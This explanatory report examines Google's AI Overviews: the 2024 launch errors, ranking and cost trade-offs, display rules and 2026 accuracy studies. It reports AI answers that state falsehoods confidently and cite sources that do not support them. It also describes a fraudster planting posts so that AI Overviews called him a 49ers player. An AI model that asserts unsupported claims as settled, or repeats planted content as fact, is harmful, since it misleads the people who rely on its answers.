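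Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, denied that the company had been careless. She said that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing, that key people had had access to the training data, and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Microsoft had also tried to make the chatbot more accurate by connecting it to Bing's search results. This partly addressed the objection about untrue details, but the Gap figures showed that it did not fully solve the problem.

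The best-known evidence of Microsoft's attitude is probably an email that Sam Schillace, one of its executives, sent in March 2023. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later", and that a company could win in the long run by introducing a product weeks before its rivals. The email cannot explain the launch of Bing, which came in February, but it shows how one senior manager was thinking while Microsoft was releasing new products every week.

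All of this evidence concerns chatbots. Bing's chatbot was part of a search engine from the start, so the objections at Microsoft apply directly to generative search answers. Bard was a separate product. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Google assured its employees in early March that Bard was "not search". Both investigations came out in April 2023, more than a year before AI Overviews, so they cannot show whether anyone at Google tried to stop that launch. They show that Google could overrule its reviewers under competitive pressure, so it is reasonable to ask how it tested AI Overviews.

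### A year of testing in search

Google moved more slowly with search than it had with Bard. Pichai explained in the March 2023 podcast interview that "search is where people come because they trust it to get information right." When Google introduced SGE that May, people had to sign up for it through Search Labs, the company's site for experimental features. The trial began in the United States, reached India and Japan in August and covered more than 120 countries and territories by November. In March 2024 Google began showing the answers to a small share of American users who had not signed up.

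Google's long trial is the strongest evidence that the launches were not simply rushed. It lasted a year, even though Bing, ChatGPT and Perplexity were all offering written answers in the meantime. Microsoft had gone from its announcement to a widely available product in three months. Google also seems to have become more selective. 9to5Google (2024), which had found SGE's answers efficient and fairly accurate the year before, noticed that AI Overviews appeared less often at their launch than SGE's answers had at its debut. This suggests that Google was not interested only in showing as many answers as possible.

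The trial could still miss a lot. People who sign up for an experiment are likely to be more interested in technology than most, and they know they are testing something. A sample of typical searches will also contain hardly any rare queries. Suppose that one search in ten million asks an absurd question for which the only relevant page is a joke. A test of 100,000 typical searches would have about a 1% chance of including such a query. A billion searches would include around a hundred, and a single user could make one of the answers famous by sharing a screenshot.

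Google moved AI Overviews from trial to general use in one large step, and if the launch was hasty, that was more because of the size of this step than the length of the trial. Google announced the feature at its annual conference on 14 May 2024 and expected it to reach hundreds of millions of people in the United States by the following week, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. It planned to reach more than a billion by the end of the year. These people had not signed up and could not turn the feature off. Google had a commercial interest in the larger audience, and Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* noted that it was soon preparing to place adverts in AI Overviews.

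### Glue on pizza and a daily rock

Within days, users were sharing bizarre answers on social media. One AI Overview suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day. A third contained the false claim, which conspiracy theorists had spread for years, that Barack Obama had been the first Muslim president of the United States. Goodwin, in *Head of Google Search*, also listed running with scissors and drinking urine among the reported advice.

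Reid, the head of Google Search, responded on 30 May in a Google blog post, *AI Overviews: About last week*. She wrote that Google had tested the feature extensively before launch by trying to provoke bad answers (red-teaming), evaluating samples of typical queries, and running it on a proportion of real search traffic. But she wrote that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature", and that some of them were entering nonsensical searches, apparently to produce errors.

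Some of the screenshots were fake, so collections of them from that month are a poor guide to how often the feature failed. Reid wrote that AI Overviews had never given the dangerous advice that people attributed to them about depression, leaving dogs in cars or smoking during pregnancy. But she accepted that some odd and inaccurate answers were real, and gave three main causes.

The first was a lack of serious pages on a subject, which Google calls a data void. Hardly anyone had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and few websites had addressed the question. A geological software company had republished The Onion's joke article about it on its website. Google's system found that page because it closely matched the query, and the model summarised it as if it were serious.

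A second cause was sarcasm on discussion forums. The glue suggestion matched a joke that a Reddit user had posted about 11 years earlier. The AI Overview repeated it without the tone and surrounding replies that let forum readers recognise it as a joke. Forums can also be excellent sources of first-hand advice, as Reid pointed out.

The third cause Reid gave was that AI Overviews sometimes misinterpreted the language on a web page, which she said happened in a small number of cases. Unlike the other two causes, this one can produce a wrong answer from a good source.

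On this basis, Reid argued that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other products based on language models might, because Google had built them to show only information that top web results supported. The rock answer supports her point, since it accurately reflected a real page. Answers based on misread pages are harder to distinguish from hallucinations, because they include claims the pages don't support.

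She also wrote that in Google's tests, AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. Google did not publish the accuracy rate, the test questions or its grading method.

### What Google changed

Google made more than a dozen technical changes in the two weeks or so after the launch. SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024) described them as a way to reduce the likelihood of inaccurate information in search results. Reid's post gave a sample:

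- better detection of nonsensical queries, so that they would not produce an AI Overview, and less use of satire and humour;
- less use of forum posts and other user-generated content where it could lead to misleading advice;
- new restrictions on queries for which AI Overviews had not proved helpful;
- further refinements to when AI Overviews appear for health queries, in addition to an existing aim of not showing them for hard news.

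All four narrow the feature by limiting either the queries that produce an answer or the pages that the model can draw on. None directly helps the model understand what it reads. That made sense as an emergency measure, because blocking a type of query is much faster than training a model to recognise sarcasm. The choice of fixes also suggests that Google could have avoided some of the errors by showing answers for fewer queries at launch. The company had set limits for news and health before the launch, and it now extended the same approach to jokes and nonsense.

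To show how rare the worst failures were, Reid said Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. News reports often repeated this figure alongside the false answers, but it covers only content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules. An AI Overview with the wrong date for a battle would not count. The figure also includes only violations that Google found, and it counts unique queries, so a violation on a popular query would count once however many people saw it.

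In June 2024 Reid told an all-hands meeting that Google should not "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems", according to a CNBC report based on a recording and carried by EMEA Tribune (2024). She said Google should take risks thoughtfully, test extensively and act with urgency, but "we won't always find everything and that just means that we respond". She added that the launch had helped teams find data voids and detect satire, and that they had learned that they needed to judge each passage of a page as well as the quality of the page or site as a whole.

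Her position was close to Microsoft's position on Bing 16 months earlier. The rock query shows the merits of this position, since a team could have tested for years without thinking of that question. But most of the people who saw the mistakes in Bing's preview and in SGE had asked to try an experimental product, whereas by June 2024 Google was learning from people who had simply typed a question into a search engine.

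### Expansion and newer models

The errors did not delay Google's plans for long. In August 2024 it extended AI Overviews to six more countries, including the United Kingdom, India and Brazil, and in October to more than 100 countries and territories. By 2025 the feature was available in 229.

Reid explained the appeal of this growth at a conference in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024). She said that besides the billions of questions people brought to Google, there were "billions of questions that people don't even ask", because asking was too hard or they did not expect to find the answer. Google hoped that AI would make searching easy enough for them to try. These new questions are also likely to include more of the unusual kind that had caused trouble in May.

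Google replaced the model several times as it expanded AI Overviews. In March 2025 it introduced Gemini 2.0 in the United States, initially for harder questions such as those about coding and advanced mathematics, and in May it added a version of Gemini 2.5. Gemini 3 became the default worldwide in January 2026. A more capable model may be better at recognising a joke or a qualification in the text it receives, an ability that the emergency restrictions of 2024 could not improve. Because the model has changed, any measurement of accuracy applies only to the one in use at the time.

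In May 2026 Google redesigned its search box. The new box still accepts short queries but expands for longer, chatbot-style conversations, according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026). Three years earlier, Microsoft had responded to its first problems with conversational search by limiting conversations to five turns.

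## Where in the system does speed cost accuracy?

A search company chooses how quickly to produce each answer as well as how quickly to launch the product. A generative answer has to appear within seconds, and cheaply enough for the company to produce billions of them. With more time and computing power, the software could read more pages, use a larger model, or check its draft more thoroughly. Evidence from the U.S. antitrust case shows some of what Google gives up to retrieve pages quickly. Much less is public about how it writes answers and decides whether to show them.

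### What a faster ranking leaves out

The clearest evidence concerns FastSearch, which Google uses to ground its Gemini models. In its 2025 ruling on remedies, the court found that FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but that its results are lower in quality than Google's fully ranked ones. The trade report *Google FastSearch Is Faster Than Google Search* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) quoted the finding and described such results as good enough for grounding. The finding does not show how much quality is lost for the added speed.

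FastSearch relies mainly on a ranking model called RankEmbed. Pandu Nayak, a Google engineer, described the model in a call with an expert witness, and the notes became a trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). RankEmbed converts the query into a list of numbers and each page into another list, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. To score a page, it multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products:

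score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

q stands for the query's numbers and p for the page's. In a simplified example with two numbers each, a query about killing weeds might be (3, 1), a page about weedkillers (2, 1) and a page about mowing heights (1, 2). The weedkiller page scores 7 and the mowing page 5. This kind of model is fast because the company can calculate every page's numbers in advance, leaving only simple arithmetic when someone types a query.

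The ordinary ranking uses much more information. According to the notes, Google uses more than 100 raw signals, including a measure of page quality, a record of which results people clicked over the previous 13 months, and PageRank, which contributes to the quality signals. RankEmbed probably captures some of this indirectly, since Google trains it on search logs and scores from human raters. But when a ranking depends mainly on one model, there are fewer other signals to correct that model's mistakes.

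Those mistakes are most likely on unusual queries. Nayak described RankEmbed as extremely fast and good on common queries, but said it could perform poorly on rare ones. Search Engine Journal's *Google Antitrust Case* quotes the court's finding that RankEmbed had particularly helped Google with rare queries. Both statements can be true, because other signals can compensate for RankEmbed's weaknesses in the full ranking, whereas FastSearch relies mostly on RankEmbed.

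Rare queries also make up a large share of what people ask. In testimony excerpted by the U.S. Department of Justice, Nick Turley of OpenAI estimated that slightly more than half of what people wanted to do in ChatGPT relied on them. This was his belief about a chatbot, not a measurement of Google's traffic, but it suggests that a weakness on rare queries could affect many answers.

### Do AI Overviews use FastSearch?

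After the ruling, some trade publications reported that AI Overviews run on FastSearch. Search Engine Journal put the claim in its headline, and Search Engine Land described it as settled fact. The publications inferred it from two of the court's findings, that AI Overviews use a branch of the Gemini family of models and that Google grounds "its Gemini models" with FastSearch. Ryan Jones, who founded the search marketing tool SERPrecon, suggested that FastSearch probably skips some spam and quality signals, which would explain why early AI Overviews had cited spammy sites.

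The testimony is narrower. Reid agreed in court that the Gemini app relies on a subset of Google's ranking through FastSearch. Nayak's notes mention only the Gemini app and Vertex AI, a cloud service that other companies can use to ground their own models. Vasant (2025) reported in *Google executives worried about 'ceding a new ecosystem' to AI search* that when a government lawyer asked Reid about AI Overviews, she agreed that their customised Gemini model works with Google's existing ranking and quality systems. Marie Haynes, the search analyst who spotted the FastSearch passage, wrote that it was not known which ranking determined the links in AI Overviews.

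Google has since published more detail in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, its documentation for website owners. Schwartz (2026) quoted the main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. For an AI Overview, the system first checks that the ranked results for the user's query are relevant. It passes snippets from them to the model, which may then run related searches across Google's index.

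The evidence therefore suggests that the Gemini app and Vertex AI use FastSearch, but doesn't establish that AI Overviews does. For the user's original query, ordinary ranking seems more likely, because Google has to rank those results for the page anyway and would save little by ranking them again with FastSearch. The related searches are harder to judge. FastSearch would save more there, because Google would not otherwise have run those searches, but the description that Schwartz quoted doesn't specify which ranking they use.

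Even with the best ranking, Google may lose information by giving the model snippets instead of whole pages. A snippet is faster and cheaper to process, but it can omit the article's date or a sentence that limits a claim to one country. Longer extracts would reduce that risk, but the model would have to process more text for every answer.

Some gaps in retrieval quality have causes other than a need for speed. Vasant reported that an internal Google slide described the web results offered through Vertex AI as lower in quality than those for the Gemini app. Reid testified that the web results were the same but that the app also received other material, such as facts from the Knowledge Graph. On either account, Google kept some of its best grounding material for its own product.

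### Time and money for each answer

Once the model has its sources, it has to process them and write an answer. For each token, a language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter (a number learned in training) that it uses. The computation needed for an answer therefore grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text it processes. If the model works through a problem before replying, it also has to generate tokens for that reasoning, which the user may never see.

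Small differences in the cost of an answer add up at Google's scale. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer costs a tenth of a cent with a small model and one cent with a larger one. At a billion answers a day, the larger model would cost $9 million more per day, or nearly $3.3 billion more per year. A company that earned nothing extra from the better answers would find that hard to justify, even if the larger model made noticeably fewer mistakes.

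Waiting time is a separate limit. At 200 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes one second to write, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand would add another five. A company can hide part of the delay by showing words as the model produces them, but then the reader sees the beginning before the whole answer can be checked. According to Schwartz, Google's documentation covers checks that Google runs before it shows a response. More thorough checks make the reader wait longer. Nayak's notes also list the computation time of language models as one consideration in Google's plans to rebuild its search system around them.

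Google sells the fast models in its Gemini family under the name Flash. In August 2026 it brought one of them to AI Mode for paying subscribers a day after the model's release, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Brings Gemini 3.7 Flash To AI Mode In Search*. A new Flash model can outperform a larger one from an earlier generation, so it should be compared with the best model available at the same time. Without such a comparison on real search queries, nobody outside Google can measure how much accuracy it loses by using a fast model.

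Comparing answers before and after an update is a poor substitute. In November 2026, Google announced an update to Gemini 4 Hydrogen in Search a couple of days after starting a broad change to its ranking. Schwartz objected to the overlap because Google describes the two systems as closely integrated. Anyone who noticed better or worse answers that month would have had trouble telling which change caused the difference.

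Google allows more computing per question in AI Mode. It uses more advanced models there than in AI Overviews, and it uses query fan-out to run multiple searches across several data sources. Running them in parallel saves time but not computing. If eight searches take 0.3 seconds each, the user waits about 0.3 seconds instead of 2.4, but Google still has to run all eight, and the model has more text to process.

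Some of the work of making answers accurate can also be done in training, before anyone searches. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (Google, 2025) says that Google trains AI Mode's model with rewards for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its inputs support. This training is expensive, but Google pays for it once rather than with every query. It also encourages the model to look up additional facts, which takes time during the search.

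AI Overviews can run related searches too, so these methods aren't entirely exclusive to AI Mode. But people who open AI Mode have chosen a longer exchange. In Google's early tests, their queries were twice as long as traditional ones. They may be more willing to wait than someone who wants a quick fact.

### When to show nothing

At the last stage, a search engine can improve accuracy without extra computing by leaving out the AI answer and showing its links. Google already does this when it doubts that an AI Overview would be good enough or would add anything to the ordinary results.

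In news, the facts can change faster than Google can check them. In March 2025, Google wrote that AI Overviews "may not appear" for current events and breaking stories. The May 2025 edition of the same document, Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), omits that sentence and a similar remark about AI Mode. Google may have relaxed the rule, or it may only have shortened the text.

Google says it will generally show ordinary web results instead of an AI Mode answer when its confidence is low. But it also expects AI Mode to answer "far more queries" than AI Overviews, and to answer more over time as its models improve. Google is therefore using part of each improvement to answer questions for which it would previously have shown only web results.

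Google sometimes generates an answer even when there is nothing to summarise. In October 2026, *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) showed AI Overviews appearing for apparent typing errors and for queries that matched no pages. One response to a meaningless string of letters suggested that it might be "a typo or random keyboard input" and invited the user to try again. That answer was harmless and arguably correct, but Schwartz complained more broadly that AI rarely admits to not knowing. This failure matters more when a query looks sensible but has no reliable answer.

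Google could also show an answer with a warning. It says that for many queries about health or money, AI Overviews tell people when to consult an expert or verify the information. A warning lets Google keep answering these queries, but it leaves readers to check information that the search engine hasn't checked.

### The arithmetic of a stricter rule

The effect of the display rule follows from a simple relation:

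wrong answers shown = queries × trigger rate × error rate

The error rate is the share of displayed answers that are wrong. A better model or better retrieval can lower it, but probably not to zero. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, cites research suggesting that even the best AI tools produce some false information however people use them. By contrast, the search engine fully controls the trigger rate.

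Suppose, using invented numbers, that people send one million queries. The system assigns high confidence to its answers to 150,000 of them, and 4% of those answers are wrong. It assigns moderate confidence to its answers to another 50,000, and 12% of those are wrong. A strict rule would display only the high-confidence answers, while a looser one would display both groups.

| | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
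|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Trigger rate | 20% | 15% |
| Error rate | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong answers shown | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Correct answers shown | 188,000 | 144,000 |

The stricter rule reduces coverage by a quarter and wrong answers by half. It withholds 44,000 correct answers to avoid 6,000 wrong ones, or about seven correct answers for each wrong one avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the subject. Most people would probably accept the errors for film release dates, but they might prefer the links for drug doses.

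This benefit depends on how well the system's confidence predicts its accuracy. If the two were unrelated, the error rate would stay at 6% and the stricter rule would still show 9,000 wrong answers. The number of wrong answers would then fall only because the system showed fewer answers overall.

By the same relation, errors can increase even after the model improves. If a better model cut the error rate from 6% to 4% and the company responded by raising the trigger rate from 20% to 35%, wrong answers would rise from 12,000 to 14,000. Users would also get many more correct answers, and accuracy would be higher on average.

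Google has cut back AI Overviews before. While the antitrust remedies were still undecided, Near Media's *Monopoly Remedy, AIOs Down Again, More Google Revelations* reported that several independent estimates found a dramatic drop in how often AI Overviews appeared. Those estimates measured only frequency, so they don't show whether the remaining answers were more accurate.

### False answers from real pages

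After the May 2024 errors, Google (2024) argued that grounding generally keeps AI Overviews from hallucinating. The company is more cautious about AI Mode, which it says may in rare cases confidently present inaccurate information. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support some claims in AI Overviews, but a model can also give a false answer without inventing anything.

One common cause of errors is a lack of good pages. Some page always ranks first, even if every candidate is poor, so the system also needs a minimum standard. Without one, the only page that addresses an odd question can become the basis of the answer, as happened with the advice to eat rocks in May 2024. Retrieving fewer documents makes this more likely, because a page that corrects the first one may be further down the list.

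The rock page was also a joke. Satire often matches a query closely because it discusses the same subject in the same words as a serious article. The signs that it is satire may be in the site's name, the other headlines or readers' replies, and a snippet can leave all of these out. Google says it is extending its protections against satire from AI Overviews to AI Mode.

Other false answers combine true statements about different people or companies. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this entity conflation. Suppose one page reports the bankruptcy of a roofing firm called Northgate and another gives the address of an unrelated Northgate in the next town. A model that treats them as the same firm could write that the company at that address is bankrupt. Each half of that sentence would have a genuine source, so a check of each fact separately would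 pass it. To catch the error, the system would also have to establish whether both pages describe the same firm. According to Forrester, two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

A page that was accurate when it was written can become outdated as opening hours, prices or laws change, yet still match a query better than a newer page. The court noted that a later version of RankEmbed needs retraining to reflect fresh data, so a ranking based on that model could lag behind events unless other signals compensated.

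Information about hunting seasons depends on the date, the place and the species. In September 2026, *Woman Calls Police on Herself* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on an Alaska woman who said a misleading AI Overview had led her to shoot three Wilson's snipes, a type of wading bird, out of season. The cause of the error is unknown. It could have been an old page, a page about another state or a misreading of the correct regulations.

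The wording of the question can also steer the answer. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may reply differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" The web has pages supporting either view, and a search based on one version of the question tends to find pages that share its premise. Additional searches for the opposing view could correct this but would take more computing.

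Planted pages are harder to deal with because someone has written them to mislead. In August 2026 federal prosecutors in Oregon charged two men with wire fraud and conspiracy, according to *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2026). The FBI alleges that one posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and the other as his financial adviser. They allegedly took about $1.3 million for fictitious investments from at least 26 women, most of whom the supposed player had met online.

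The man had presented himself as an injured 49ers player on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player" because of his false posts. He also allegedly shared a screenshot of an AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team, as further evidence for his story.

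Google describes its links as corroboration, meaning that the cited pages support the answer. In this case several sites could have supported the claim, but one person was behind all the posts. Real corroboration would require independent sources, such as the team's roster. Finding the roster and noticing that his name was missing would take another search and another reasoning step.

Search engines faced planted content long before they used language models. Nayak's notes describe how advertisers built large websites full of useless pages to attract searchers, and exploited a signal that judged pages by the number of links to them. Google had to develop new signals in response. If a faster ranking leaves out such signals, it loses some protection against planted pages. There is no evidence that FastSearch played a part in the footballer case. Since the court document mentions search engines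 as well as AI, the false posts may have misled slower systems too.

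## How often are the answers wrong, and do their sources support them?

Google has not published a comprehensive, independently checked accuracy rate for AI Overviews, as the data scientist David Bader told Ortiz (2026) in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. Outsiders have to run searches and check the answers themselves, and in 2026 they produced two large sets of measurements. Oumi, an AI startup, tested accuracy and found that 9% of the answers to a set of factual questions were wrong. Xu and colleagues tested whether the cited pages supported the answers to popular searches, and found that they did not support 11% of the claims.

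### A test with known answers

The *New York Times* asked Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, to measure how often AI Overviews were right. Oumi used SimpleQA, a standard test from OpenAI with 4,326 short factual questions. According to Ortiz, OpenAI had people browse the web to write the questions and find the answers. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. It also had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two of OpenAI's older models, hallucinate.

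Oumi automated the rest. Its software typed each question into Google, expanded the AI Overview and took a screenshot, which a separate model converted to text. If no AI Overview appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the AI Overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, compared each claim in the overview with the passages Google had linked to.

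The newspaper published the results in April 2026, in an article syndicated as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, as the newspaper named it | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported (calculated) | about 54% | about 40% |

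The last row multiplies the share of answers that were correct by the share of correct answers that their links fully supported. Oumi's own figure for the second round is 39%. Between the two rounds, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported also fell, by about a quarter.

An AI Overview counted as correct if it gave the right answer to the question, but it counted as fully supported only if its sources backed every claim in it, including details nobody had asked for. An answer could give the right opening date for a museum and still fail the support check by adding a ticket price that none of the links mentioned. The 56% of correct answers that were not fully supported may therefore include some whose main point had a source. When Oumi counted individual claims instead of whole answers, it found support for 67% of them in the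 second round.

Oumi noted that models trained to reason before answering may hallucinate more, and suggested that something similar had happened here. The newer model could also have written longer answers, with more claims that could fail, or Google could have changed how it picks links. Oumi said it could not see what text Google gives the model. A claim might come from a part of the page outside the linked passage, or from a page that Google did not list.

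Oumi dates the rounds only to late 2025 and early 2026. "Gemini 2" is an imprecise label, because Google had added a version of Gemini 2.5 to AI Overviews in May 2025. The newspaper wrote only that Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions in October. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* reported that Google began sending the hardest questions to Gemini 3 in November. It became the default for everyone on 27 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The October round therefore came before any use of Gemini 3, and the February round came after the full switch. Google may also have changed its retrieval and display rules in those four months, so the new model may not explain all of the improvement. Google has since replaced the model again, so the 91% applies only to February 2026.

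### What the wrong answers looked like

A Google AI Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day. The overview linked to a Facebook post that did not mention the opening, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. It expressed no doubt about the date, although none of these sources settled it.

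Google's AI Overviews were sometimes wrong even when Google had found the right source, because the model misread or ignored it. For a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists him among its 165 inductees, yet the AI Overview said there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes another case, in which Google found the right tourism website for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River as the one west of the city.

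Oumi found that Facebook was the second most cited site and Reddit the fourth. Google cited Facebook in 5% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones. That gap is too small to explain many of the errors.

### Google's objections

Google responded that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson argued that SimpleQA contained wrong answers, that its questions did not resemble real searches, and that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another.

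Errors in the answer key would mostly make AI Overviews look worse than they are. If the key were wrong for 2% of questions, a perfect search engine would score only about 98%. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own fact-checked set of about a quarter of the same questions. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. That comparison covers the models alone, not AI Overviews, and even a three-point difference would be a third of the 9% error rate.

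Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection that the questions were unrepresentative was "somewhat valid". OpenAI picked SimpleQA questions that at least one of its models had got wrong, so they are probably harder than most searches. But they are easier in another respect, because each has a settled answer that does not change, whereas people also search for breaking news, disputed subjects and advice that depends on their circumstances. The 9% could be too high for simple lookups and too low for those queries.

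An AI can check thousands of answers faster than people can, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejected 3% of correct answers, a true accuracy of 94% would be measured as 91%. Oumi checked a small sample by hand and adjusted its estimates for the errors it found. In 25 accurate AI Overviews, HallOumi produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Since 3% of 25 is less than one, these rates are presumably for individual claims, not whole answers. Oumi gave no error rates for the model that judged correctness, which it calls GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.

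Oumi analysed only AI Overviews whose links all pointed to specific passages that its software could find, a limitation Google did not raise. Oumi did not publish how many of the 4,326 searches met this condition. The newspaper counted 5,380 cited sources in the whole analysis, little more than one per search, although AI Overviews typically have about eight links. Unless that count leaves out repeats, the results on whether sources support the answers may be based on only a fraction of them.

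The test is still useful despite these flaws. Both rounds used the same questions, so flaws in the benchmark are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. In its own tests, Google found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, and it said that AI Overviews were more accurate because they retrieve pages first. If Google's test and Oumi's are comparable, retrieval removes roughly two-thirds of the model's errors.

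### From a percentage to millions of errors

The *New York Times* noted that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that it gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion a year is about 571 million an hour. Multiplying by the trigger rate and by Oumi's 9% error rate gives:

| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million |
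| 50% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million |

The first row is based on the false assumption that every search produces an AI Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that half of searches do and arrived at 616.4 million wrong answers a day, which matches the second row. The third row uses the share of trending queries for which Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview.

The figures in each row are estimates, because nobody has counted these errors. They apply an error rate measured on deliberately difficult questions to everything people type into Google, including the names of websites they want to visit. They also assume that an answer is equally likely to be wrong whether Google shows it often or rarely. Google says it withholds answers when it has doubts, and Oumi's software repeated its searches until an AI Overview appeared, so the test may include answers that most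 people would not have seen.

The trigger rate is almost as uncertain. In December 2025, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, by Grossman, Liu and colleagues, reported AI Overviews for 51.5% of 5,000 representative queries from real users but only 8.1% of trending ones. The second row's assumption of half may therefore be more accurate for ordinary traffic than the third's. At that trigger rate and a guessed error rate of 2%, Google would still produce about 6 million wrong answers an hour. Millions an hour is plausible under many assumptions, but the evidence doesn't support a much narrower estimate.

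### Checking 98,020 claims against their sources

To avoid artificial questions, Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which their software typed into a fresh browser with no search history. These queries had no answer key, so the researchers checked whether the sources supported the answers rather than whether the answers were true.

Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, extracted the claims, checked them against the full text of the cited pages and gave each one of five labels:

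| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

Claims with the last three labels make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call inconsistent with their sources. One "incorrect" claim was that Artemis II, NASA's crewed mission, orbits the Moon. According to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Claims that no cited page addressed were more common than contradicted ones, so a reader who follows the links will more often find nothing about a doubtful claim than a correction.

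The researchers checked both stages by hand. Two people reviewed the claims that the model had extracted from 100 AI Overviews. Only 24 of 1,379 were faulty, but the model had missed another 273 facts, about a sixth of the total, and nobody knows whether the sources supported those equally well. The reviewers then examined 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 verdicts of "omitted", "incorrect" or "ambiguous".

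Both mistakes favored the AI Overviews, one in a "clear" verdict and one in a "vague" verdict. Twenty verdicts are a small sample for checking the "clear" label, which covers 85% of the claims. If one in 20 "clear" claims had no support, the unsupported share would rise from 11% to about 15%.

Other problems could make the unsupported share look too high. The software did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so it could mark a claim as unsupported when a video backed it up. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, largely because temperatures and forecasts had changed by the time the software downloaded the weather pages. A range of roughly 5% to 15% is therefore more defensible than exactly 11%, and it applies to popular searches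 made from one place in the United States.

After the researchers removed real-time queries such as school closures, sources supported between 85.9% and 94.8% of claims in 18 of the 19 categories. Health had the highest share, although this does not show that the medical information was right. Politics and science were also above average, possibly because Google has stricter requirements for sensitive subjects.

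### Why the two studies disagree about support

Oumi found support for 67% of claims, and Xu and colleagues found it for 89%. The questions explain some of the gap, since obscure facts have fewer pages to support them, but the difference in method probably explains more. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues searched the whole of each cited page and accepted vague support. Oumi's test is closer to the experience of someone who reads only the highlighted passage.

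The studies' results are much closer to each other when they count whole answers. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of AI Overviews were fully supported, and Oumi found that 44% of correct AI Overviews were. The average answer contained about 13 claims, so even a low failure rate per claim leaves many answers with at least one unsupported claim. If 11% of claims were unsupported and these were spread at random, about 22% of answers would be fully supported. The actual share was nearly twice that, which means the unsupported claims were concentrated in certain answers. In 64 AI Overviews, no claim was supported.

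Repeating a search can also change the result. Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews for the same query on different days and found identical wording in only 0.06% of pairs. The two sets of links overlapped by 16% on average. Changes in the news may explain some of this, but Grossman and colleagues sent the same queries twice at the same moment and still found that sources varied more in AI Overviews than in ordinary results. An error or a correct answer in a screenshot may therefore disappear when someone else tries the query. These differences should largely average out over thousands of queries.

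### The questions that get answers most often

AI Overviews are far more common for some kinds of question than for others. Xu and colleagues grouped their queries by first word:

| First word | Queries | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| how | 535 | 84.3% |
| why | 139 | 73.4% |
| when | 431 | 72.6% |
| where | 1,092 | 65.5% |
| what | 663 | 60.6% |
| is | 533 | 55.5% |
| who | 353 | 47.9% |
| did | 211 | 39.8% |
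| All non-questions | 51,195 | 9.5% |

The trigger rate rose with query length even among queries that were not questions, from 3.4% at two words to 38.7% at six or more. The rate for all queries also rose around some major events, reaching 32.1% on 2 April, the day Artemis II launched.

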